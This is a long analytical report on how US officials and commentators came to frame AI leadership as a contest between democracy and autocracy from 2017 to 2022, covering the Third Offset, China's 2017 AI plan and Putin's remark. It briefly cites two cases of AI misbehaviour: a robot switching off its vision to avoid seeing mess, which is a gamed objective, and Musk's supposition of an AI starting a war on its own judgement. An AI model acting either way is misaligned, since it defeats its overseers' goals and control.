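# How US national security debate came to treat AI leadership as a contest between democracy and autocracy, 2017–2022

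## What the framing claims, and how US officials discussed AI before 2017

Between 2017 and 2022, American officials, advisers and commentators came to describe leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between political systems as well as between states. In October 2016, the White House published a survey of AI that dealt mainly with the economy, research, regulation and safety. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body set up by Congress, called competition in AI a contest of values. Between those dates, the view took hold that what matters about leadership in AI is whether a democracy or an autocracy has it. This view, which this report calls "the framing," combines four separate claims.

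- The power claim: the leader in AI will gain leading military, economic or political power.
- The rivalry claim: states are competing for that lead, and one state's gain is another's loss.
- The regime claim: the use of AI, and the world order that follows, depend on the leading state's political system.
- The policy claim: the United States and other democracies must therefore stay ahead.

People can accept any of these claims without accepting the others. *Narrating and Practising the US–China "Tech War"* (Bode, Ducci and Lee, 2025) notes that in the 1980s Americans cast Japan and Germany as technological rivals and read their progress as a sign of American decline. Both countries were allies and Japan was a democracy, so the worry depended on the power and rivalry claims but not the regime claim. An economist may accept only the power claim, expecting AI to enrich both the leading country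 and its trading partners. A human rights lawyer may accept the regime claim, fearing what an autocracy would do with a lead, but reject the policy claim because a treaty looks safer than a race. A senator may want the United States to lead for the sake of jobs at home, regardless of which country comes second.

Writers often give evidence for one of these claims and then conclude another. For example, a figure for Chinese research spending is relevant to the claim of rivalry, but it does not show how China would use a lead. Each document and episode from these years therefore needs checking against all four claims.

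### The White House reports of 2016, and AlphaGo

The Obama administration's main statement on AI was *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The report followed five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. Most of its 23 recommendations concern domestic matters such as data on self-driving cars, rules for drones, the training of AI specialists, and the fairness of software that judges consult in sentencing and bail hearings. On safety, the council quoted at length from a technical paper about an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or switch off its own vision to avoid seeing any mess. The council thought worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect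 on current policy.

Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council wanted steady increases, above all for basic research that companies had little reason to fund. A companion document set out a plan for that spending. In a follow-up report on automation and jobs, the Executive Office of the President called for "aggressive policy action" to help the workers whom automation would hurt.

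The council did recommend that the government monitor AI in other countries, especially for milestones that might foreshadow a leap in capability, and it named American leadership and economic competitiveness among the aims of foreign policy on AI. But it mostly proposed cooperation. It noted that several breakthroughs had come from research that crossed borders, and that American officials had already discussed AI with Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy. China is not on that list, although it belongs to the United Nations and to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, where AI had also come up. All six partners were democracies, but the council did not give that as a reason for choosing them. The chapter on foreign affairs therefore contains a mild, mainly economic power claim, a trace of the rivalry claim and no regime claim.

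The AI event that most people noticed in 2016 was a Go match in Seoul that March, in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, by three games to none. Go has far too many possible positions for the kind of search that had won at chess in 1997, and many specialists had expected it to take another decade for a program to beat the best players. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, later called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that had alarmed Americans in 1957.

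The comparison goes well beyond what happened. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and its opponents were professional players who did not represent any government's research programme. The matches were good evidence that machine learning was advancing faster than experts had expected, which has some bearing on the power claim, but they were not evidence of a contest between states, let alone between political systems.

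### The Third Offset and Robert Work's hypothesis

By then the Pentagon had been discussing AI and rivalry together for more than a year. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense under Obama, was the chief advocate of a programme called the Third Offset. He was already presenting it to allies in January 2015 (Work and Palomeros, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, 2015). An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's strengths with better technology and new ways of organising forces, instead of matching the opponent's numbers.

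Work told the history that December in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), a speech at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the 1950s the United States offset the larger Soviet armies in Europe with battlefield nuclear weapons. The threat to use them stopped being believable once the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity, so from 1973 American planners turned to conventional weapons accurate enough to do the same job. These guided weapons gave the United States some 25 years of military dominance, but by 2015 Russia and China were close to matching them, and the technology was spreading to smaller powers. The third offset was to rest on AI and autonomy, chiefly on teams of people and machines. In one example Work gave, a missile in a salvo records how enemy ships defend themselves and transmits the data, and a commander uses the analysis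 to reprogram the next salvo.

Work made both the power claim and the rivalry claim in this speech. He said that great-power competition had re-emerged, two years before this became official doctrine, and quoted a Pentagon advisory board's view that the United States was already in an AI competition "whether we like it or not". His version of the policy claim was modest. Because commercial firms were driving the technology, everyone would have it, and the United States "shouldn't count on a lasting advantage". The best it could do was to keep moving first. Work defined a rival by its military strength rather than by its political system. He used the political scientist John Mearsheimer's definition of a great power as a state that could put up a serious conventional fight against the strongest state and has a nuclear force able to survive a first strike.

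Work made the claim about regimes later, when he turned to the role of people in the plan. He suggested that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link, do not trust them, and so "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". He introduced this as a hypothesis, but in the next sentence he asked "Why do I know that?" and answered that Soviet planners had meant to fully automate their "reconnaissance strike complex", a network joining sensors to long-range weapons. He said Americans who had "grown up in a democracy" would beat people who had grown up with the same gadgets under an authoritarian regime. Freedberg (2015), a defence journalist, reported the same theme from a November speech, in which Work recalled two amateurs with three computers winning a chess tournament against much stronger players. Work concluded that good teamwork between person and machine could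 beat either alone, and that America's people were the asset China could not copy.

Work also thought the competition might change an authoritarian rival. According to Pellerin (2015), who reported for the Pentagon's news service, he said in November that if the United States forced such a rival to adopt its methods, the rival's military "and ultimately their society" would change in ways that made war less likely. In December he said, more cautiously, that giving soldiers more initiative would bring "a more democratic approach inside their armed forces", which might help the United States in the long run.

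The evidence for the hypothesis was thin. It consisted of one plan from the Soviet Union, which had dissolved in 1991, and a remark by Russia's top general that fully robotic units might soon fight on their own. About China, Work said only that it was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. When an interviewer asked whether machines might one day decide on their own to shoot, Work replied, according to Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset foster innovation*, that this was more likely under authoritarian governments, and he again used the Soviet example.

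His December speech also included a counterexample, Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, which decides for itself which incoming rockets will land harmlessly and can be ignored. Israel automated it for speed, not because it distrusted its soldiers, and Work expected more such automation in air and cyber defence because people react too slowly. The United States had not ruled out autonomous weapons either. Work insisted that only humans should decide to use lethal force, except in defence at machine speed. But according to the National Science and Technology Council, the Pentagon directive then in force neither prohibited nor encouraged building weapons that select and attack targets on their own, though it required senior officials to review them. One could also argue the reverse of Work's hypothesis, since a ruler who fears losing control has reason to be wary of weapons that act without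 orders.

Still, Work's argument is an early claim that a state's political system shapes how it will use AI. It is narrower than later versions because it concerns military command and has little to do with surveillance or world order. Unlike them, it treats autocracy as a handicap that would lead a rival to use AI badly in war. That is a reason for confidence, and it does little to show that an autocracy's lead in AI would be a disaster. But Work allowed that a rival could erode the American advantage if it learned to trust its junior leaders.

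### Engagement and its end

Work's hope that competition would loosen up an authoritarian rival was similar to an earlier hope about China. From the Clinton administration to Obama's first term, US policy towards China was called engagement, which meant trade, investment, scientific exchange and a place for China in international institutions. According to Bode and colleagues, policymakers assumed that a stable and prosperous China would serve American interests better than a poor and unstable one. This assumption rested on a theory that free trade makes countries depend on each other, and that interdependent countries cooperate more and fight less. Many in Washington also hoped that China would change politically. George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy predicted that China would in time find social and political freedom to be the only source of national greatness.

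Both parties gradually gave up the policy. Bode and colleagues date the start of the turn to Obama's second term, from 2013. The 2008 financial crisis had already made comparisons with China less flattering to the United States. China then began building up land in the South China Sea, which Work dates to December 2013. Donald Trump's administration turned the complaints about China into official doctrine. It said China was stealing American intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year and had modernised its military partly through access to American universities and firms. Joe Biden's administration continued this approach. When a 1979 science agreement with China came up for renewal in 2023, officials worried that China was gaining more from it than the United States was, and they extended it for only six months at a time until late 2024.

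The White House formally broke with past policy in its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017), which set out the president's foreign and defence policy. It wrote that past governments had assumed engagement would turn rivals into "benign actors and trustworthy partners", and that "for the most part, this premise turned out to be false". It also said Americans had expected support for China's rise to liberalise the country, and that this had not happened. That judgement is hard to dispute, but supporters of engagement had also argued that it would bring peace and trade between the two countries, and there its record looks much better.

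### The strategy documents of 2017 and 2018

The administration released the security strategy on 18 December 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2017 National Security Strategy* summarises its main theme as the return of great-power rivalry to the centre of world politics. The White House described this rivalry in political terms from the start. It presented the country's struggles with China and Russia, as well as with North Korea, Iran and jihadist groups, as contests between "those who favor repressive systems and those who favor free societies". In the Indo-Pacific it saw a competition between "free and repressive visions of world order". But the same document also calls the strategy "guided by outcomes, not ideology", and allows that the intentions of China and Russia "are not necessarily fixed".

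AI had a small part in all this. The White House listed it with gene editing and encryption among technologies important for growth and security, and noted that the field was moving fast. It wanted to preserve the American lead in research and technology because, it said, competitors were acquiring intellectual property unfairly. It connected AI to the nature of a regime only in a passage on propaganda and data, where it wrote that China used data and AI "to rate the loyalty of its citizens to the state" and used the ratings to decide about jobs and more. The White House cited no source for this and overstated the case. China's social credit schemes were then a patchwork of blacklists and local trials, and no national loyalty score existed. Still, the argument was new among these documents, because it concerned how an autocracy would govern with AI, whereas Work had discussed how one would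 fight with it.

Some readers read too much into the mentions of AI. *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI* (2018), an article on the defence technology news site C4ISRNET, said that AI had "officially become a national priority", but that nobody yet knew how the administration planned to advance it.

On 19 January 2018, a month after the security strategy, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis released the Department of Defense's public *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), which replaced terrorism with competition between states as the main concern of US national security. The department wrote that China and Russia wanted "to shape a world consistent with their authoritarian model", by which it meant a veto over other countries' economic, diplomatic and security decisions. It listed AI among the technologies that would let the United States "fight and win the wars of the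 future", and promised to invest broadly in its military uses. Like Work, the department warned that much of this technology would come from private companies and that rivals would be able to get it too. The department wanted AI for military advantage and did not connect it to the authoritarian model it attributed to China and Russia.

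## China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and its American readers

AI had a small part in the American strategy documents of 2017 and 2018, and a Chinese document did far more to persuade people in Washington that the United States was in an AI race. China's cabinet, the State Council, completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. On 1 August, four specialists in Chinese technology policy published a full English translation, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), so almost from the start American readers could check what they heard about the plan against the text.

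### The targets and the admitted gaps

The State Council set three deadlines, each with an output target for the core AI industry and another for related industries.

| Deadline | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | above 150 billion yuan | above 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | above 400 billion yuan | above 5 trillion yuan |
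| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and applications, and become its primary centre of AI innovation | above 1 trillion yuan | above 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018), an Oxford University study, explains that the targets are for gross output, which counts sales to other industries as well as to final users. Ding compared them with a market research firm's estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. If that estimate was right, the industry had to grow tenfold in three years to reach the first target.

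The State Council ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents, and first in speech and image recognition. But it acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries in areas including basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software, and wrote that the supply of top talent was "far from meeting demand". It also presented the plan as a response to the major developed countries, which it said were already treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, and were issuing plans of their own.

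The plan, which alarmed Washington, seems to have been partly a response to American policy. Ding reports that some analysts saw similarities between the plan and the Obama administration's reports on AI, and that the Chinese military had raised its investment in AI after the Pentagon announced the Third Offset. Two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment" for China, as did Kai-Fu Lee. Ding warns that Americans may be too quick to assume that Beijing reacts to events as they would.

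Most of the text is a long list of things the State Council wanted people to invent or build, from surgical robots to smart fisheries. Military-civilian integration gets one dense paragraph. Civilian and military researchers were to share results, laboratories and technical standards, and AI was to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. Law and ethics get more space. The State Council wanted the first ethical norms by 2020, a system for assessing and controlling the safety of AI by 2025, and more comprehensive laws by 2030. It also called for research on who is liable when AI does harm, penalties for the misuse of data, and international cooperation on rules, but as Ding points out, it gave few specifics.

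### Which of the four claims the plan makes

In the plan, the State Council presented AI as a source of national power, calling it a "strategic technology that will lead in the future" and a new engine of growth. It also described AI as "a new focus of international competition" in which China should build a first-mover advantage. But it did not treat every foreign gain as a Chinese loss, since it also called for open-source sharing, joint research and foreign laboratories in China. It wanted China to lead for the sake of growth, national security and what the Communist Party calls the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation.

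The plan is good evidence for the first half of the regime claim, about how a state will use AI. The State Council expected AI to detect changes in the thinking and mood of groups promptly, and thereby play an "irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". It asked for video analysis, biometric identification and "police products", and for monitoring platforms to serve neighbourhood management, criminal investigation and counter-terrorism. The same section also covers food safety and earthquakes, and nearby pages cover schools, hospitals and elderly care. But the government clearly meant to use AI to watch its citizens, and it was soon doing so on a huge scale in Xinjiang.

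The State Council also told officials to use "the advantages of the socialist system to concentrate forces to do major undertakings". The passage concerns the planning of projects, research bases and recruitment, and it means that the state can direct money and people to the tasks it chooses, though out of context it can sound like a declaration of ideological rivalry. The plan's next principle is that the market should dominate, with companies choosing which technologies to pursue.

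The plan contains little to support the second half of the regime claim, about world order. Its international goals concern markets, research and standards. The State Council wanted Chinese AI companies to "go out" and buy or found businesses abroad, and it wanted states in the Belt and Road programme, through which China builds infrastructure and trade links, to adopt AI quickly. It also wanted China to help write international standards and set up international AI organisations. It did not state an aim of spreading China's political system. Beijing may still have had one, since a government would be unlikely to announce it in a plan for science and industry, and exported surveillance tools could strengthen other autocracies whatever the exporter intended. Evidence of a worldwide contest of political systems would still have to come from other sources.

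Chinese officials tried to calm foreign readers. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) that a vice minister of science and technology said the plan was not aimed at challenging "the international status of certain countries". In English, Xinhua described the plan's goal as becoming "a major center" of AI innovation, rather than the world's primary centre. These assurances are weak evidence of China's intentions, because a government that wanted to displace the United States would have given them too.

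### The translators and Elsa Kania

The translators published a commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), on the same day as the text. They disagreed somewhat about how much the plan mattered to other countries. Rogier Creemers, of Leiden University's Asia centre, called it a "Santa's list" of wishes that said little about how to fulfil them beyond spending money. He expected the government to put real resources into the plan, but thought it a mistake to see it merely as a "ploy for world domination", because military modernisation was one goal among many and Chinese officials were thinking mainly about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country.

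Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw a science ministry of waning importance trying to stay relevant while private companies did the important work. They also questioned what it would mean for a country to lead in AI, since a Chinese company might build the world's best software for processing Chinese and still be unable to sell it for use in other languages. They came close to describing a contest between democracy and autocracy when they wrote that China's rules for AI would reflect its ideology, and that the United States and the European Union should therefore develop approaches reflecting their own values. But that is a reason for democracies to write their own rules, which they could do whether or not they were ahead in AI.

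Elsa Kania, the fourth translator, was more worried. She thought China might overtake the United States, and that the Party would direct AI towards its own interests, including the use of facial recognition to find dissidents. That November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), her report on China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Drawing on Chinese military journals, official plans and press reports, she found that the PLA expected AI to be critical to military power in a new kind of "intelligentized" warfare. Some of its thinkers foresaw combat too fast for human minds to follow, which is the "singularity" of her title. The PLA might use swarms of drones to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers, and it might benefit from private firms' progress through military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology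 between companies and the armed forces.

Kania also suggested that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to remove people from combat decisions, and that legal and ethical concerns would probably restrain it less. This resembles Robert Work's hypothesis about authoritarian armies, but Kania had studied Chinese sources, whereas Work had relied on a Soviet plan. Her evidence was stronger on what Chinese officers hoped for than on what they would do. She noted that the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy, that opinions within it probably differed, and that it was likely to worry about keeping control of its machines. She also said that China still lagged in cutting-edge research. Her recommendations included more American research funding, better policies for attracting talent, and efforts to reduce the danger of an arms race.

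### Eric Schmidt and the "Sputnik moment"

Eric Schmidt brought the plan to a wider audience on 1 November 2017. He was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. He summarised the plan in a talk transcribed in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), saying that China would have caught up by 2020, would "be better than us" by 2025 and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He said he had read the plan, but the State Council had promised a world-leading level by 2025 only in some technologies and applications.

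Schmidt's forecast was milder than his summary. He assumed the American lead would last another five years, by which time the two countries would "possibly" be level, and found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017), published the same day, reported that he expected China to catch up in about five years and then pass the United States "extremely quickly", but in the transcript that phrase describes the catching up.

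Schmidt compared the moment with Sputnik, which led to the creation of NASA, and with the building of the interstate highways. He said the country had benefited enormously from the highways, whether or not it had needed them to move missiles. The country could act out of fear or a wish to lead, he said, adding, "I don't care how we get there". He wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research and an immigration policy that would admit talented Iranians. Schmidt was therefore using China partly to argue for policies that he wanted anyway and could have defended on other grounds.

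In his speech, Schmidt made the power claim, the rivalry claim and a version of the policy claim, but he said almost nothing about what an autocracy would do with a lead. When a State Department official asked about an arms race, he replied that Chinese progress did not necessarily mean there would be one. He doubted that the United States could keep the technology from other countries, because so many people understood the mathematics and AI had no equivalent of the nuclear material that governments can control. He said Americans should be "more like us" instead of copying Chinese policy, and he mainly meant that they should invest in research and young talent.

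Work, by then out of office, was in the audience. He told Breaking Defense that the speech reminded him of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev saying "We will bury you". He also said the Chinese expected AI to raise their economic growth by 26 percent by 2030. The plan contains no such figure. The number matches a forecast by the consulting firm PwC, which Ding cites, but that forecast was for the size of China's economy in 2030, not its growth rate. Work wanted the US government to pay to educate AI students, who would then serve in a reserve corps. Asked whether the United States would make such an effort without a shock, he said that if it waited for a Sputnik moment it would be "too far behind".

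Talk of Sputnik spread quickly. Work repeated the comparison to CNN that month in *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (Cohen 2017), which presented the race as already under way. In December, Gregory Allen of CNAS, who had helped to prepare the transcript of Schmidt's talk, took up its warning in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*. He wrote that China had announced it would lead the world by 2025, five years earlier than the State Council's date for overall leadership, and he called Chinese dominance likely unless American policy changed massively. But he also saw the weakness of the comparison with Sputnik, which had shown Americans that they were behind in rocketry, whereas in AI they were still ahead. He too thought that the Sputnik moment had been China's.

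Allen mentioned Chinese surveillance, including the use of facial recognition to publicly shame jaywalkers in Shenzhen, but he used it to show that one technology can serve many purposes. His case for American action rested on military and economic power. When American readers discussed China's political system, they often used it to explain why China might win. A year later the columnist Ignatius (2018), in *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S*, described a "top-down command economy" directing money and its best people to AI. Work had argued in 2015 that authoritarian rule would be a handicap in using AI for war, but it now looked like an advantage in developing the technology. That efficiency made China a more worrying rival, but it was not evidence of what China would do with a lead in AI.

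### Ding's measurements

In March 2018, Jeffrey Ding of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity, challenged four beliefs about Chinese AI: that it began with the 2017 plan, that Beijing directed all of it, that China was winning an arms race, and that nobody in China discussed safety and ethics. To test whether China was winning, he built an AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capability from four factors that drive progress. He used whatever figures he could find for China and the United States. The scores below are percentages of the world total.

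| Ingredient | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of chip production; funding of firms making one kind of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | Number of firms; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

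China therefore had about half the American score. Some people in the industry argued that China's wealth of data would outweigh everything else, so Ding worked out how much data would have to matter for the two countries to tie. His answer was more than four times as much as each of the other factors, though solving the equation with his figures gives a little over five times.

Ding called the index a first cut, and it is rough. The number of phone users is a crude proxy for data, and counting experts does not measure how good the best of them are. Some of the figures were also disputed. For investment, Ding used a source that gave China 6.6 percent of the world total, but he also cited one that gave China 33 percent and the United States 51 percent. Using the second source raises China's score to about 19 and leaves the American score at 33. The Axios headline, *Chinese AI is half as good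 as U.S. capability, report says*, is misleading because Ding estimated each country's share of the ingredients for AI and did not compare the quality of the systems they built.

These results are evidence against the idea that China was already winning. They are weaker evidence against Schmidt's view, because he had also said that the United States was ahead and was warning about how fast China was advancing. Some of Ding's own figures support that warning. Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from about 11 percent the year before, while American start-ups received 38 percent.

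Ding's study also weakens the rivalry claim by showing how much the American and Chinese AI industries depended on each other. American companies sold AI chips to China, researchers in the two countries wrote papers together, and foreign shareholders owned large parts of the Chinese technology companies Tencent and Alibaba. The number of American-backed investments in Chinese AI start-ups rose from 5 in 2016 to 20 in 2017. Ding judged that economic benefit was the main immediate reason for China's interest in AI, but he also wrote that China's use of AI at home could offer a model of "robust authoritarianism" that might appeal to other countries. He raised this as a possibility to watch. It is the international half of the regime claim, and it does not appear in the plan itself.

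### A wish list that still moved money

Ding objected to the picture of a China run from the top because ministries, cities and companies were pursuing their own interests. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out, and ministries were competing for control of AI policy. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), an analysis from a research group on China's economy, took the argument further. Private companies had most of the skill in AI, and Beijing could not tell them what to invent. Many foreigners instead pictured something like China's high-speed railways, which the central government designed and state companies built. The plan's strategic objectives, which foreigners quoted, fill about 530 words in English, while its list of tasks runs to more than 6,700. MacroPolo called the tasks a "wish list" for local officials,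 who could hope for promotion if they delivered some of them.

MacroPolo thought Creemers was right to call the plan a Santa's list but had underestimated the effect such a list could have. Local governments were putting tens of billions of dollars into AI. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan, about $1.3 billion, into an AI investment fund and offered research subsidies of 5 million yuan to each company that moved there. A branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on person-tracking software for security cameras, which shows that the plan's passages on public security also led to purchases.

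The central government also set measurable goals for some of its wishes. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). By 2020, face recognition in complex moving scenes was to detect more than 97 percent of faces and identify more than 90 percent correctly. Software for translating between Chinese and English was to be more than 85 percent accurate. The ministry also specified the speed and energy efficiency of AI chips, an area where MacroPolo acknowledged that Beijing did give orders from the top.

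The plan did not cause all of this spending, as Tianjin's earlier fund shows, and the spending did not guarantee success. MacroPolo expected large-scale waste and corruption. It thought subsidies and public contracts would help spread technology that already worked, but saw no guarantee that they would produce scientific breakthroughs. Ding found that none of the 911 investment funds set up by local governments and state companies had yet sold a stake in a company at a profit. American readers were right to take the plan seriously as a sign of where money would go, but wrong when they treated its deadlines as a forecast or assumed that its many authors and local interpreters all thought alike.

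### The plan beside AI+

Specialists writing in 2025 and 2026 tend to see the 2017 plan as an early step in a policy that has changed with circumstances. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) write that China's top leaders began paying close attention to AI that year. They argue that policy has since moved back and forth between promoting growth and tightening control, depending on the state of the economy and how strong the leaders think China is in technology.

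AI+, a newer initiative to spread AI through the whole economy, invites comparison with the 2017 plan. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* traces it to the government's 2024 work report and calls the detailed directive that followed in 2025 China's most comprehensive AI blueprint so far. The name recalls Internet+, an earlier drive to digitise traditional industries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Beijing believes that Internet+ proved a method it can reuse, which begins with the central government clearly signalling demand. MacroPolo described much the same mechanism in 2018, and it has brought some of the same problems. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, reports that local governments short of cash are joining in while many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes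 new efforts to stop local officials wasting money on ill-considered data centres.

In 2017 the dispute over misreading China concerned deadlines and who was ahead. Now it is more often about whether China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article, traces American fears of losing an AI race to the reception of the 2017 plan, although Work had been warning of an AI competition since 2015. It reports that the AI+ directive does not mention AGI and that the new five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Webster, who helped translate the 2017 plan,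 said he saw little in China of the "epic, messianic narrative" that Americans attach to AGI.

This is good evidence against the idea that Beijing has organised itself around a race to AGI. It is weaker evidence against rivalry in general, since countries also compete over factories, exports and weapons. Trivium China reads the AI+ directive partly as a plan for competing abroad. A practical attitude to AI also does not make its political uses milder. Sheehan's list of the Party's goals includes political ones, and in 2017 the State Council counted social stability among AI's purposes.

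## Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after China released its AI plan, Vladimir Putin told pupils on the first day of the Russian school year that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The remark was much easier to quote than the plan, and American officials and analysts repeated it for years, often without what he said next.

### The lesson in Yaroslavl

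Putin was in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow, for a national "open lesson" called "Russia Focused on the Future". The Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. The lesson included videos about Russian projects such as nuclear icebreakers, a launch centre for very heavy rockets, and telemedicine. On the same visit he was also to meet pupils at a forum where, according to the Presidential Library's *President of Russia* (2017), the space agency Roskosmos, the nuclear company Rosatom and other large employers would help them choose a career.

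Putin did not mention AI in his opening remarks to the pupils, which are in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). He talked mainly about Russia's thousand-year history and choosing a profession. But he also said that some countries had larger populations and better technology than Russia, and that Russia would have to make "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He said he meant competitors rather than "enemies of every stripe", which he called a sad subject and did not want to discuss that day.

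AI came up elsewhere in the event, along with space, medicine and the human brain. The American news site GantNews gives the fullest sequence of his remarks on AI. Putin called AI the future of all mankind and said it brought huge opportunities as well as threats that were hard to foresee. He then said that "whoever becomes the leader" in AI would be "the ruler of the world". He added that it would be better if no one "pair of hands" gained a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader, it would share its technology with the world as it did with nuclear technology. The Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler* (2017) gives a stronger warning, that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable". It also reports his forecast that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender.

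Putin's promise to share AI technology as Russia shares nuclear technology offered less than it seems to. Russia shares nuclear technology mainly by selling reactors, which earns money and ties the buyers to a Russian supplier, and it does not share its nuclear weapons. His warning against an AI monopoly is easier to believe, because Russia had little chance of holding one and so had good reason to oppose it.

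### What Putin claimed, and what his listeners added

Putin made the power claim in an extreme form and gave no argument for it. He came close to the rivalry claim, since the world can have only one ruler, though his offer to share softened it. He said nothing about political systems and did not say that the leader would be a state. AIwire's *Putin* (2017), a trade press report from the same day, took "leader" to mean a company, a country or a region such as the European Union.

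Anyone who accepted both Putin's sentence about ruling the world and his sentence about monopoly could conclude that nobody, including the United States, should get far ahead in AI, which is close to the opposite of the policy claim. In *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, Meyer (2017) compared the warning with the fears of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others that one AI project might advance so fast that its competitors could never catch up, giving its developers, or the AI itself, inordinate power.

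The remark became evidence that AI leadership was a contest between democracy and autocracy because of who had made it. The argument was that if the leader in AI will rule the world, and an autocrat who has seized part of a neighbouring country wants to be that leader, a democracy should get there first. Putin supplied only the first step of this argument, and he was no expert on AI. Americans who would not have trusted him on Ukraine or their own elections were quoting him as an authority on the future of technology. Even if he was right about the power of AI, they still had to show that Russia could take the lead and that it would use AI worse than a democracy would.

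The remark is better evidence for the rivalry claim. A ruler who believes that the leader in AI will rule the world may act on that belief even if it is false, and other governments may then respond.

### Elon Musk's reply

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and a founder of the AI laboratory OpenAI, drew a similar conclusion three days later. He was replying to an article in The Verge. The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk voices concern on AI's potential to cause World War III* (2017) quotes the article's headline, which used "the nation that leads in AI" in place of Putin's "whoever". Musk named China, Russia and "soon all countries" with strong computer science, and wrote on Twitter: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo."

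In a second message, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Musk Responds to Putin AI Predictions on Global Dominance*, Musk added that an AI, rather than a country's leaders, might start the war if it judged a pre-emptive strike to be the most likely way to win. He had worried about AI long before Putin spoke. Fortune (2017) noted that in July he had called it the greatest risk "we face as a civilization" and asked for government oversight. Two weeks before his reply to Putin, he and more than a hundred other technology leaders had warned the United Nations about autonomous weapons.

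Musk accepted that countries would compete for the lead in AI, but he saw the competition itself as the danger, whichever country was ahead. He did not distinguish democracies from autocracies. In his view, an American effort to stay ahead could make war more likely, so Putin's remark, which others used to argue for a race, could equally be used to argue against one.

### How Americans quoted the remark, 2017–2020

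Early reports from the Associated Press, GantNews, Meyer and Quartz (*Vladimir Putin sees global monopolies and drone wars within artificial intelligence*) included Putin's warning about monopoly alongside the remark. Meyer complained that "more excitable outlets" had turned the remark into a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future of war*, published the same month, said the reassuring parts had already got "lost in the din".

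Advocates of American action soon began citing the remark. On 20 November 2017, CNAS (2017) published a commentary calling for congressional hearings, written by someone who had co-written a study of AI for the US intelligence community. The commentary mentioned the talks then under way in Geneva about restricting robotic weapons, said that "not everyone is eager to participate", and then quoted Putin, although he had not been discussing limits on weapons when he spoke in Yaroslavl.

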